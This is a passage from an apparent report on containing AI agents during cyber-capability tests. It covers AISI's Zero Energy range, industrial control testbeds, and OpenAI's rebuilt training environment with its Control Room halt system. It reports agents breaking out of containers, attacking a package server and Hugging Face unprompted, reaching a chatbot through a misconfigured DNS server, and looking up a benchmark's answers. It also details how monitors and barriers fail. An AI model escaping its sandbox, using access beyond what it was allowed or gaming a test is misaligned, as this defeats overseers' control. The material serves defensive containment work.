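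The results therefore do not show that the Astra models could have entered the simulated company from outside. The error has less effect on the comparison with AISI's earlier ranges, since those also begin after the attacker has gained a foothold. Because the fault was in the range and not in the models' set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start, but it still failed. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test starting positions outside and inside the network separately.

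The error shows the risk of relying on a network diagram, which records the connections the designers intended rather than those the router's settings allow. The NCSC's reviewers could have been right that the design contained no complete route, because the extra access came from a setting that departed from the design. AISI's own review also missed the setting, even though the range was built to be hard to break into. A laboratory's ordinary test environment is unlikely to get more scrutiny.

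A simple connection test might not have found the fault either. The router would probably have refused an ordinary attempt to reach an internal server from the agents' machine, and the tester would have concluded that the barrier worked. The route opened only to traffic with a false source address. Before a run, an evaluator should therefore have someone try to defeat the barriers, as well as checking that they block normal traffic. The router should also filter traffic by the connection it arrives on, since the sender can falsify the source address.

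Combinations of small faults are even harder to spot on paper. In a separate exercise, a model found a five-step route into other users' data on a shared system. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

### The boundary around the range

The router error gave the agents a better start inside the simulated company but no route out of the test. AISI ran all the Zero Energy tests with the internet off, so keeping the agents offline did not depend on the range's internal router. AISI also monitored the agents separately to keep them within the limits of the test, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

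After the July incident on its other ranges, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, AISI resumed most of its evaluations only after making the changes it had promised. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from November 10 to 13.

The barriers inside a range are part of the test, while the boundary around it contains the agent, even when both use the same kinds of software. AISI wants to know whether an agent can get through the simulated company's firewalls, so a breach there is a test result, but a breach of the outer boundary is an incident. Similarly, Zero Energy's automated defences belong to the simulated company, and an agent may switch them off as part of its task, but it must not be able to reach the system that keeps it within the test.

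This suggests that no component of a range that the agent is allowed to attack should also help to contain it. An evaluator could easily break this rule by accident. For example, a simulated company needs a router at its edge, and the evaluator might save effort by connecting that router to the laboratory's network and configuring it to block the agents. With a fault like the one in Zero Energy, the agents might then reach the laboratory. Monitoring might not catch them at once, since attack commands are normal on a range.

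Turning off the internet also does not create an air gap, because commands and results still have to pass between the language model and the range. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that, after OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, security experts said ordinary restrictions on internet access might no longer contain the most capable models and fully isolated environments might be necessary. A laboratory that runs its own model could put the model's servers inside the isolated environment. An outside tester such as AISI would find this much harder, because the developer would have to hand over the model or build the test environment around it. Such testers therefore need a narrow, closely monitored connection to the model.

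### From attack skill to containment

AISI says that Zero Energy supports OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical", the top level of the company's scale for cyber capability. A model reaches this level if it can either develop working zero-day attacks against many hardened, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is evidence mainly for the second condition, because the agents received a goal but no hints, and the specialists knew of no complete route to that goal.

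The systems that contain an agent are also targets, and they resemble the range. A hypervisor's host, a firewall, a package server and the staff accounts that control them form a small network that may be misconfigured. On Zero Energy, the Astra models worked out how to attack unfamiliar services and made the tools they lacked. These skills would be just as useful against a laboratory's own systems. In OpenAI's July incident, agents had already used similar skills against a package server without anyone asking them to.

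The strength of the containment should depend on the strongest attack the agent might manage. If the agent can exploit only known flaws and common misconfigurations, an updated and carefully configured VM with no network route out is a reasonable barrier. If it can break into a hardened network where nobody has planted a way in, the evaluator should assume it will find at least one mistake they don't know about. The containment then has to hold after any one part fails, so it needs a second barrier that doesn't share the first one's software, settings or passwords.

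A laboratory should not relax containment because a model fails on a hard range, even though it can treat success as a reason to strengthen containment. An escape may need only one careless setting, whereas Zero Energy requires a long series of successes. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and OpenAI rated it "High", one level below "Critical". Sol was still one of the two models that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, though the other, a stronger research model, did most of the work.

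Success on Zero Energy also doesn't show that an agent can break out of a VM. The range tested attacks on Windows accounts and network services, and none of the agents' tasks required a VM escape. A hypervisor exposes far less to an attacker than a company network does, and an agent might excel at attacking one and fail at the other. Even an agent that can defeat every server in a range can't attack a machine it has no way to reach. This is the main argument for removing services from the agent's surroundings instead of trying to harden them.

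Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports a separate test, is more cautious. It concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the capabilities observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This need not contradict AISI's result, because Zero Energy, though hardened compared with earlier ranges, had outdated software, a disabled Windows protection, a faulty router and nobody responding to alerts. Together, the two results suggest that a complete, current set of defences may still stop such a model, but they do not show that any particular laboratory has those defences.

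Irregular's figures also support live monitoring. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on Irregular's individual tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that require evading detection, it barely improved on Sol, scoring 52% compared with 51%. Even the fastest Zero Energy run lasted more than five hours, which would give a monitor that can stop a run within minutes many chances to notice something. But a containment system might contain a much shorter route than Zero Energy did, and a score of 52% means that the model already evades detection about half the time on those tasks.

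Models are improving so quickly that an evaluator who starts building a range now should choose barriers for a stronger model than any available today. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length would slightly more than double during the five months it takes to build a range like Zero Energy. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded the trend.

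Smaller laboratories will soon face the same problem. Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to reach cyber capability comparable to Astra's during 2027. Universities and companies will then be able to run such agents on their own ranges without a developer's filters or monitoring, and often without specialists to review the router.

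## Water and power testbeds, and how they are kept apart from working plants

Long before Cooling Tower, engineers were building industrial testbeds, mainly to train staff and develop intrusion detection systems. *ICSSIM* (Dehlaghi-Ghadim, Balador and colleagues, 2022) sorts these testbeds into three kinds. A virtual testbed simulates everything, including the water or electricity. A semi-physical one combines simulation with hardware, often real PLCs that control a simulated process. A physical one is a small working plant.

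The type of testbed affects containment because it determines what an agent can damage. In a virtual plant, the agent can damage only the host and whatever it can reach from there. Real controllers may keep an agent's changes after the run ends, and a physical plant adds moving water, electrical power and people in the room.

### Fully virtual plants

*GRFICSv3*, an open-source simulated chemical plant from Fortiphyd Logic, runs in Docker containers on a single computer. It includes a process simulation, a PLC, an operator screen, an engineering workstation, a machine stocked with attack tools, and a router between the plant's control and office networks. ICSSIM is a kit for building such simulations. Its example is a bottling factory with two PLCs and a program that recalculates the water level and other physical values every 50 milliseconds. *ICS-SimLab* (2025) generates its containers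 from a configuration file that lists the devices, connections and control logic, so a researcher can switch to another type of plant by editing the file.

These simulated plants are attractive for testing agents because they are cheap and a laboratory can reset them after every run. But their developers designed them for human students and researchers, who have no reason to break out. Dehlaghi-Ghadim and colleagues describe each ICSSIM container as having a private kernel, which is wrong, because Docker containers share the host's kernel. An evaluator who believed the description might leave out the VM that should surround the whole simulation.

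The Docker version of ICSSIM also replaces the wires between sensors and controllers with a SQLite database file that the containers share. The process simulation is designed to write the sensor readings, and the PLCs only to read them. SQLite has no user accounts to enforce this, so an agent that took over a PLC's container could perhaps falsify the readings at their source. The evaluator might then credit the agent with an attack that a real sensor wire would not allow.

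An earlier version of GRFICS ran as five VMs on host-only networks, according to the tool directory CybersecTools. A host-only network lets VMs reach one another and the host, but nothing beyond. GRFICSv3 is easier to install, but its containers share a kernel, so it isolates an agent less well. Its installation notes also tell users who hit a certain networking error to put the name of their computer's real network interface in the configuration file. Docker's macvlan networks use such a name, and according to Docker's *Networking using a macvlan network*, a container on one appears to other devices to be physically attached to the real network. An evaluator should check which kind of network the file creates before starting an agent.

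Some virtual plants also depend on cloud services. In *Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems*, Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama and colleagues combine ICSSIM with Amazon's cloud and several providers' language models to simulate a fleet of small nuclear reactors. Their agents work under a supervising agent, and filters block unsafe commands. These controls are reasonable for the defensive agents they study. An attacking agent that took over a simulated machine could send traffic from it without passing through the filters, so containing that agent would also require a network boundary.

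### Real controllers with a simulated process

Real PLCs have flaws and quirks that simulated ones may lack. In the nuclear testbed of *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026), real PLCs take over selected functions of a full power-plant simulator and exchange data with it through a network switch. The reactor's physics is still simulated in software, so researchers can study attacks on real equipment without risking overheating a reactor.

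*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the same arrangement to test AI agents. It combined four commercial PLCs with four simulated processes and ran 240 attempts with five language models. The agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process and a harmful objective. It had to work out which protocol the PLC used and which values in the PLC's memory affected the process.

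The agents achieved a lasting harmful effect on the simulated process in 75 of 240 attempts (31%). In 98 attempts, the agent never obtained a valid reading from the PLC. It did in the other 142, and in 137 of those it also changed a value that affected the process. More than half of the 137 reached the full objective. Learning to communicate with an unfamiliar controller was therefore the largest single obstacle. Agents that overcame it usually found something harmful to change, so an obscure protocol is poor protection for a real controller that an escaped agent can reach.

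Several features of PLCBench are worth copying. The agent's commands run in an isolated sandbox, and a program outside it checks each action before executing it. Separate recorders outside the sandbox capture the network traffic and the state of the process. Fixed rules then score the attempt from these records, ignoring the agent's account. Zhou and colleagues also reset the equipment and verify the reset, because one agent's changes to a PLC can otherwise persist into the next run.

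Their prompt forbids agents from using the PLCs' management functions, but the incidents of summer 2026 showed how unreliable written limits can be on long runs. A firewall could enforce the ban. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's NCSC wrote in 2026 with partners in six other countries, recommends firewalls that can interpret individual industrial commands. Such a firewall could let an agent change a PLC's values but block it from replacing the PLC's program.

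### Small physical plants

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) in Singapore has operated since March 2015. iTrust, the university research centre that runs it, lists six stages in *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, from raw-water storage through chemical treatment and filtration to reverse osmosis. The plant treats about 19 litres a minute and, according to Dehlaghi-Ghadim and colleagues, occupies about 90 square metres. Its water circulates in a closed loop, so an attack that disrupts treatment does not send unsafe water to anyone's tap.

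However, SWaT has another physical connection, which can carry treated water to a neighbouring testbed that simulates distribution, as iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* confirms. An attack on one testbed could therefore affect the other through the pipe, even with no data cable between them. iTrust also runs a power testbed. Electricity raises the same issue, because a testbed that feeds power into the public supply affects a working system whatever its network settings. An evaluator should list pipes and power lines along with the network connections.

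Power testbeds can be very large. The US national testbed for supervisory control systems includes 61 miles of 138-kilovolt line, according to Dehlaghi-Ghadim and colleagues. Few laboratories can build anything similar, but a virtual copy can replace some of the work. In early 2022, iTrust prepared a virtual twin of all six SWaT stages for an international exercise (iTrust, 2022). Participants could attack it by altering network traffic or targeting individual valves and pumps.

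Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, has tested an AI agent on a scale model of a water plant. PNNL runs the model for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, alongside models of a dam, a seaport, a wastewater plant and a freight railway. The water plant model has real pumps, valves, tanks, sensors and PLCs. PNNL replaced the dangerous parts of the treatment process, using air instead of ozone and LEDs instead of ultraviolet lamps. An attack can still make a tank overflow, but it cannot release toxic gas.

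In summer 2025, PNNL researchers connected Claude Sonnet 4 to a set of prepared attack tools and had it reconstruct attacks on this plant so that defenders could check their protections. According to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), reconstructing an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours instead of the usual weeks. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* adds that in one run, a prepared tool for bypassing a Windows security feature failed, and the model switched to a different known method.

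PNNL's only statement about isolation is that the agent launches its attacks in a "siloed, offline environment". Neither organisation explains how Claude, which normally runs on its developer's or a cloud provider's servers, worked with an offline plant. The model's change of method suggests that it was receiving results during the run, which would have required a link or relay. "Offline" may mean only that the plant had no internet connection of its own. A laboratory copying the experiment should not assume that PNNL had an air gap between the plant and the model.

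### What each means of separation guarantees

Laboratories have four common ways to separate a testbed from other networks.

| Means | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | No network traffic in either direction while it lasts | Storage media, visiting laptops, forgotten radio links |
| Data diode | No data flows backwards, whatever the software settings | Harmful or secret content in the permitted direction |
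| Firewall between zones | Only permitted traffic passes, provided that the rules are right and the firewall has no exploitable flaw | Mistakes in the rules, and all movement within a zone |
| Virtual network | The simulated machines reach only what the host's settings allow | A wrong setting, or an agent that takes over the host |

An air gap is the strongest of these, but it is hard to confirm from a network diagram. The NCSC warns that an unsecured radio link may be missing from the diagram and still form part of the network's edge. SWaT, for example, has wireless access points as well as cables. Air-gapping it would require switching off the access points and any wireless adapters in the computers.

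A data diode uses hardware to make data flow in only one direction. A firewall rule can also make a connection one-way, but an administrator or an intruder can change the rule, whereas no setting can reverse a diode. The NCSC stresses that a diode guarantees only the direction of flow, not the safety of the contents. A malicious file can still exploit a flaw in a program on the receiving side.

The agent's connection to its language model has to carry traffic both ways. Using two diodes, one for each direction, creates an ordinary two-way connection. The NCSC calls this a bad pattern when software on the trusted side has to process untrusted data and coordinate the exchange.

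Firewalls can be more selective, and NIST recommends rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels of a plant. In the Purdue model, a common scheme for dividing industrial networks, the physical process is level 0, the controllers are just above it, and the business systems are levels 4 and 5. A business computer at level 4 should therefore not be able to contact a controller directly. A buffer zone, often called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), holds the few servers that both sides need.

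### Plant rules and an attacker who starts inside

The international standard IEC 62443 generalises this idea. As the NCSC summarises it, a designer groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and defines controlled paths, called conduits, between them. Traffic should pass between zones only through these conduits. Haratzmüller et al. (2026), in *ISIA-AF*, followed the standard when they divided a manufacturing testbed into a shop floor, a buffer zone and an enterprise zone. They put an attack client in each zone and connected their recorder to a port that copies all network traffic.

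One proposed layout puts the recorder and the program that directs the attacks in the buffer zone, because all traffic between the other two zones passes through it. This is convenient for scripted attacks, but with an autonomous agent it would put the experiment's controls on a network that the agent is trying to take over. The recorder should sit outside the range and receive a copy of the traffic over a one-way link into the recorder, and the directing program should not be connected to any of the range's networks.

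Much of the official guidance for plants suits a test range poorly because it addresses a different threat. A plant's operator mainly wants to keep attackers out, so the NCSC advises that all connections should start from inside the control network and, where possible, carry data only outwards. On a range, the attacker is the agent, which is already inside. Freely allowing outbound connections would give it what it needs to escape, and an outward-pointing diode would let it send data out, though it would receive no reply. A range's diodes should therefore generally point inwards. The main exception is the diode that carries copied data out to the recorder, so the recorder needs its own isolated network.

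NIST comes closer to what a range needs when it advises making outbound firewall rules as strict as inbound ones. The NCSC recommends dividing networks further to limit what a malicious employee or compromised supplier can reach, and NIST points out that barriers between zones don't stop movement within a zone. But both assume that most activity inside a plant is legitimate, whereas on a range the attacker has permission to break into the controllers and may spend many hours trying.

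Because industrial traffic is repetitive, NIST suggests learning what is normal and looking for departures from it. This advice also needs adjusting for a range, where attacks are normal too. The method works very well at the outer boundary of a closed range, where there is normally almost no traffic, so a single unexpected connection is reason enough to stop the run.

Plant operators also treat isolation as an emergency measure. The NCSC asks them to plan how they would disconnect a site during an attack while keeping essential data flowing. A virtual range can run disconnected all the time because no one depends on it for water. The NCSC also suggests that one-way telemetry can stay up after everything else has gone down. This is still useful for a range, because the evaluator will want a record of what the agent does after the other connections are cut.

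The simplest way to apply these rules is to treat the whole range as one untrusted zone, even if the simulated plant has its own zones and firewalls. The guidance then applies to the few conduits between the range and the laboratory. NIST may eventually say more about this case. Its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), which opened the revision of its 2023 guide in January, proposes new material on artificial intelligence and digital twins (virtual copies of physical systems).

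### A simulated water works, connection by connection

Suppose a laboratory builds a small water works with three PLCs. One runs the intake pumps, one controls the chlorine dose, and one fills a water tower. An operator screen shows all three, and a historian stores their readings. Each of these machines, along with the computer the agent attacks from, runs in its own VM on one server. The builder is considering six outside connections, each with a sensible purpose.

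| Connection | Purpose | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Live plant data | Realistic readings | Replace with a stored copy |
| Vendor support | Repairs to the control software | Remove; the vendor works on a separate copy that no agent uses |
| Software updates | Current versions and tools | Replace with files installed before the run |
| Name lookup | Machines find one another by name | Replace with a local service that forwards nothing |
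| Engineer's laptop | Programming the PLCs | Remove; use a simulated workstation and a separate management computer |
| Cloud control account | Starting, stopping and resetting the VMs | Keep outside the range, in an account that controls nothing else |

The test hardly needs live data. A recording lets every agent face the same conditions, which makes their scores easier to compare. Goh, Adepu and colleagues recorded the SWaT testbed in normal operation and under attack for *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*. The builder could start from these readings, which involve no working utility. A recording cannot respond to the agent's actions, so the builder should use it to set up a process simulation that calculates what happens when, for example, the agent closes a valve.

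If a test requires current readings, the plant should first send them to a copy of its historian in a buffer zone, as the NCSC recommends, and a diode should carry them from there into the range. Both the plant and the range need data to flow only in that direction. Even so, a single mistake in installing the link could expose a working plant to an attacking agent, and it is hard to imagine a capability test that would justify that risk. Cybersecurity Dive (2026), drawing on Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, reports that during an intrusion at a Mexican water utility, an attacker's commercial AI model quickly identified the control systems without prior industrial context.

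Plants can receive vendor support through a brokered connection, in which the vendor logs in to an intermediate server that relays approved traffic to the equipment. On a range, that server would be another indirect path out. The vendor can instead diagnose a fault on a clean copy of the VM in a separate environment. The laboratory then rebuilds the range with the corrected version and gives the vendor no access to the copy that the agent attacked.

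Software updates should also arrive as part of a fresh build. OpenAI's package server showed the risk of letting a running sandbox fetch its own software. If the range has no network link for delivery, someone will have to carry files in on a storage device, which should not be used with an ordinary laboratory computer afterwards. The NCSC calls malicious code that enters a trusted network on an infected device "contamination", but here the device is more likely to carry malicious code out of the range.

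Name lookup is an easily overlooked way for data to leave a testbed. A normal lookup server forwards any query it can't answer to other servers, and a sandboxed program can hide data in those queries. The local server should resolve only the names of machines in the water works and return an error for everything else. It should run in its own VM with no outside network connection, so that a configuration mistake cannot restore forwarding.

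The engineer's laptop is the most dangerous item on the list for an ordinary laboratory, because it moves between networks and holds passwords for several of them. The simulated water works still needs an engineering workstation, since a real attacker would look for one, but this can be another VM that holds only fictional passwords. The builder manages the range from outside through the hypervisor. Under the NCSC's rule, the computer used for administration must be at least as trustworthy as the system it manages, so an engineer should never log in to the hypervisor from a machine the agent can reach.

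The range needs a cloud account to start and stop its VMs. Many cloud services let a VM fetch temporary login credentials from a fixed internal address, and the builder should disable or block this for every machine in the range. The account should also have no rights over the laboratory's other systems, so that an agent that obtained its credentials could destroy the simulated water works but not much else. The provider's settings should prevent the account from creating a network route out of the range, since an agent might use the credentials to do so.

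After these decisions, two flows remain that were not on the builder's list: the agent's link to its language model and the one-way copy of the network traffic for the recorder. The recorder's software interprets data that a hostile agent may have written, so it should run in a disposable VM too.

### Passwords, drawings, names and addresses

A range can expose a real plant even if the agent never leaves the range. Suppose the water utility provides configuration files to make the simulation accurate, and the files contain working passwords, network addresses and drawings of the pumping stations. The agent will read the files as part of its task, and their contents will then appear in its transcript, which may pass through the model provider's servers and later reach the researchers who analyse the run.

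A successful run on an exact copy produces a tested plan for attacking the plant, which is a more serious secret. Anyone who obtained the transcript could follow that plan. The builder should therefore change the details that identify the plant and keep those that make the engineering realistic. Changing passwords and addresses does not make the copy less realistic. The builder can also easily change the names of valves and pumps, the site layout and the alarm thresholds, provided that the pumps, tanks and chemical doses still behave correctly together. iTrust avoids much of this problem because its virtual twin copies a university testbed, not a utility's plant.

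A simulation built to test whether a particular plant's protections work has to include those protections, so some of its information will be sensitive however carefully the builder disguises it. The laboratory should then handle the transcripts as carefully as the plant handles its own drawings, and may have to use a model that runs on the laboratory's machines.

Published passwords are a smaller problem. GRFICSv3 comes with simple logins that its developers publish so that students can get started. An agent may know them from its training data, in which case the test measures its memory. They also become dangerous if someone reuses them on the server that hosts the simulation, as the default VM credentials in the container benchmark showed.

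Fictional names need care too, as Irregular found when a real website shared the name of its invented company. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical standards, has reserved the domain ending ".test" for testing. Nobody can register a public domain with that ending, so a simulated utility that uses it can't be confused with a stranger's website. The IETF has also reserved ".example" for documentation and ".invalid" for names that should never work.

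However, the agent can tell from a ".test" name that it is in a test, which may change its behaviour. A laboratory that wants a more natural name can register an ordinary domain and keep it for as long as anyone might run the scenario, including outside researchers who have copied it. The laboratory then controls that name on the real internet and should make sure an agent would find nothing there.

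The IETF has also reserved three blocks of 256 IP addresses for documentation, beginning with 192.0.2, 198.51.100 and 203.0.113. No one owns these addresses, and internet operators are not supposed to carry traffic to them. They suit the parts of a range that represent the public internet, such as the outside address of the water company's office.

Most simulated plants use private addresses, which any organisation can reuse on its own network. *Version 2 of the Graphical Realism Framework for Industrial Control Simulation (GRFICS)* gives its PLC network an address beginning with 192.168, as do many office and home networks. Private addresses don't work across the public internet, but they do work within the laboratory. If the virtual network is connected to the real one by mistake, an agent looking for a simulated PLC might find a printer or file server at the same address. The builder should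 choose a block of addresses that the laboratory uses nowhere else.

Careful naming prevents an agent from reaching a stranger's system by following its instructions. It does not stop an agent that reaches real systems by another route, as happened in two of the incidents that Anthropic reported. Software inside the range may also contain the real addresses of its maker's update servers. The range therefore has to block all outgoing traffic by default. Safe names and addresses then limit the damage if someone makes a mistake with the block.

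### Interlocks that software cannot override

On a physical testbed, network isolation protects the outside world but not the people beside the equipment. The agent is allowed to attack the controllers, so the evaluator has to assume that it will eventually send the pumps and valves the worst possible commands. SWaT's supervisory computer, like those in many plants, can override the programs in its PLCs. A safety limit that exists only in a PLC's program therefore does not protect against an agent that controls that computer.

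An interlock is a mechanism that prevents a dangerous combination of actions, and on a testbed it should work without any computer. On a water testbed, a float switch near the top of the tank can cut power to the pump when the water lifts the float, whatever the PLC commands. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure exceeds a set level, and an overflow pipe carries excess water to a drain or return tank. A person beside the equipment also needs an emergency stop button that disconnects the power directly.

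Many plants have separate safety controllers that shut down the process when a reading becomes dangerous. These controllers are also computers, and attackers have targeted them. Zhou and colleagues cite Triton, malware that struck a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, among the attacks showing that compromised control or protection functions can affect physical operations. A testbed may include a safety controller as one of the agent's targets, but the evaluator then needs a simpler mechanical or electrical backup. NIST notes that safety may require separating systems physically rather than through software settings.

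Some PLCs have a key switch on the front. NIST advises operators to leave it in the "Run" position except when reprogramming the controller, because this position normally blocks changes to the program. The key is useful on a testbed because an agent on the network can't turn it. But the agent can usually still change the values the program works with, which is how the agents in PLCBench caused their harmful effects.

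The interlocks also have to handle the evaluator's own emergency measures. If a monitor detects an escape attempt and cuts the network, the PLCs may lose contact with one another while a pump is running. NIST recommends designing equipment to fail to a known safe state and warns that a loss of communication can trigger a shutdown. Before the first run with an agent, the evaluator should cut the connection at several points in the process, with the tanks full and the pumps at full speed, and confirm that the plant stops safely each time.

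Limiting the energy and materials in the testbed is safer still. PNNL uses air and LEDs, which removes two hazards that an interlock would otherwise have to control. Small pumps, low pressures and a closed loop with a fixed amount of water also reduce hazards. The substitutes make some results less realistic. For example, an LED cannot show whether an attack on the lamps would leave bacteria in the water, but the process simulation can calculate that.

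## OpenAI's rebuilt test environment, autumn 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it was closing the routes its agents had used in July. On September 20, a research model in a training run reached the internet through the service that looks up network names. OpenAI suspended work on its most capable models until October 1, and over the next seven weeks it described the environment it had rebuilt. The environment is far larger than any cyber range and is used mainly for training, but both must give agents tools, realistic material and a connection to a language model, and a capable agent may attack whatever supplies them.

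### The failure of September 20

News reports give different dates for the failure. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* gives September 2, which is probably an error. OpenAI dated the failure to September 20 in an October 23 statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The company attributed the failure to a misconfiguration in the domain name system (DNS), which handles name lookup.

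The agent had to work out who wrote a blog post from biographical clues. It had a search tool and a stored copy of the web, and OpenAI had meant it to have no live internet access. The search tool returned unrelated results, and the agent's attempts to query other search engines directly failed, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which quotes the company's incident report. The agent then guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find information. It downloaded the benchmark's questions and scoring program from the stored copy and looked for the answer in them.

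The agent started testing the network only after that. A proxy blocked its direct request to a public chatbot, but it found that the environment's DNS server could reach the public internet and used that server to get answers from a chatbot. After a trial question about the capital of France, it sent 18 more, of which 14 contained clues from the task and four asked how to get wider web access. Events followed much the same order in July, when agents that could not finish their tasks looked for help at the sandbox's boundary.

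According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company was strengthening its sandboxes, reducing standing privileges and removing shared services that might be vulnerable. It designed the new network controls so that "a single compromise of a workload or supporting service" would not by itself open a way to the internet. In September, however, the agent did not have to compromise anything, because the DNS server's configuration let lookups out. Controls that limit the effects of a failed component do not protect against one that works but is misconfigured, so an evaluator has to check for both failures and misconfigurations.

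Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour in less than 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it soon afterwards. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not, and the reviewers were unsure whether it should have. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. The August procedure set a limit of 30 minutes for the most serious alerts. OpenAI had thus improved its detection considerably since June, but it still had no reliable way to stop a run after an alert.

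OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any other use of them with tools. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, points out that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. The reported 11-day pause is measured from the incident. Much of the other work may have stopped somewhat later, because OpenAI first stopped the affected run and then decided on the wider pause.

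OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers and restricted DNS queries to approved domains and record types. The company also decided not to resume training this model, even though training had correctly penalised the behaviour. A penalty works only after a model has misbehaved, so it cannot replace a barrier during training.

### The new layers

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, the July attack showed why a laboratory should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The company now combines several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. It wants the limits on an agent to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach" them, as quoted by IANS. The table lists the main layers and the earlier failures they address.

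| Layer | What it does | Earlier failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted sandbox | Reduces the privileges of the agent's code | On July 9, two agents broke out of their containers |
| Virtual machine | Puts a second kernel between the workload and the computer | On July 19, agents left the package server's container through a flaw in the kernel it shared |
| Network limits on each agent | Allow contact only with approved services and agents | From April to July, agents exchanged messages on the package server |
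| Network limits on the whole cluster | Cut supporting services off from the internet too | In July, the package server gave agents its own internet access; in September, the DNS server did |
| Stored copy of the web | Lets agents browse without touching live websites | In May, agents used a cache with live access to set up a relay outside |
| Monitor and halt system | Detects misbehaviour and cuts off the model's output | In June, responders let a suspicious run continue; in September, the automatic stop failed |

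Some people at OpenAI had favoured the second layer before the attack. The Stack reports that Abhishek Bhardwaj, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, argued in a public talk on July 1 that microVMs were clearly better than containers or gVisor for running agents' code.

Results from October strengthen the case for a second kernel. OpenAI's security team had an upcoming model search the latest Linux kernel for flaws that would let an ordinary user become administrator. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that the agents concentrated on about 7% of the code, the security-relevant parts that such a user can reach. They listed 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours and reproduced 1,724 of them. They built working attacks for 948 distinct flaws, at an average cost of $1,279 each. By the end of the ten-day exercise, kernel developers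 had fixed 61 of the flaws in the main source code and were preparing fixes for another 43.

A fully updated host was therefore still exposed to hundreds of flaws that one laboratory already knew about. The target machines ran a desktop version of Linux, and a tightly restricted container would put some of these flaws out of reach, though probably not all. In an early run, 20 of 200 reported successes used a different unknown flaw from the one the agent had been working on, so blocking one route does not reliably stop such an agent. Updating the kernel remains a sound precaution against the published flaws in SandboxEscapeBench, but it is much weaker protection against a model that can find new ones at this price.

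The network limits also apply within the cluster, where an agent may communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorised. Diario TI also lists identity controls, traffic filters and network segmentation.

OpenAI has built what it calls an "offline world" of indexed and stored web pages to use in place of the live internet. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents keep their browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments but use them only inside this world. OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". Some tests may therefore still use a live connection, and those would need stronger justification than the rest.

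A stored web copy would suit a cyber range too, but a copy of a large part of the web may include the answers to the test. In the September run, the agent found a benchmark's questions and scoring program in the copy. The builder should search the copy for the range's own design documents, solutions published by earlier participants, and working passwords that strangers have left online, like those OpenAI's agents used in May and July. These passwords are useless while the barrier holds, but an agent that later escapes could take them with it.

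### Stopping a run within 35 seconds

OpenAI announced its halt system, Control Room, on November 9. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each research job gets an identification number from Control Room when it starts. The job sends this number with each request for model output to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a monitor or a researcher marks it as terminated in Control Room. The engine then rejects the job's further requests, and the agent can no longer decide what to do next.

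The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the engines briefly cache recent permissions instead of looking up permission for every request. OpenAI wants to eliminate this delay. It put the check in the inference engines because they have only a few central code paths, whereas thousands of research jobs run different and frequently changing code. A stop that depended on each job's own code could fail in any job, and a capable agent might interfere with it.

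If Control Room breaks down, the engines refuse every request. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this rule already applied to research on the most advanced models in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. The company also checks continually for models running outside the system. Without the refusal rule, an agent could disable Control Room to avoid being stopped. The rule also makes Control Room an attractive target for sabotage, since taking it down would halt the laboratory's research, but for containment a halt is better than letting agents run with no way to stop them.

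CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* stresses that the 35 seconds begin only when a person or system orders the stop. The delay in September was caused by a failed automatic stop and uncertainty about whether to intervene. Control Room addresses the first cause, but it helps with the second only if OpenAI lets its monitors order stops themselves and accepts some false alarms. OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system or how many of the stops were mistaken, and no one has independently measured the 35 seconds.

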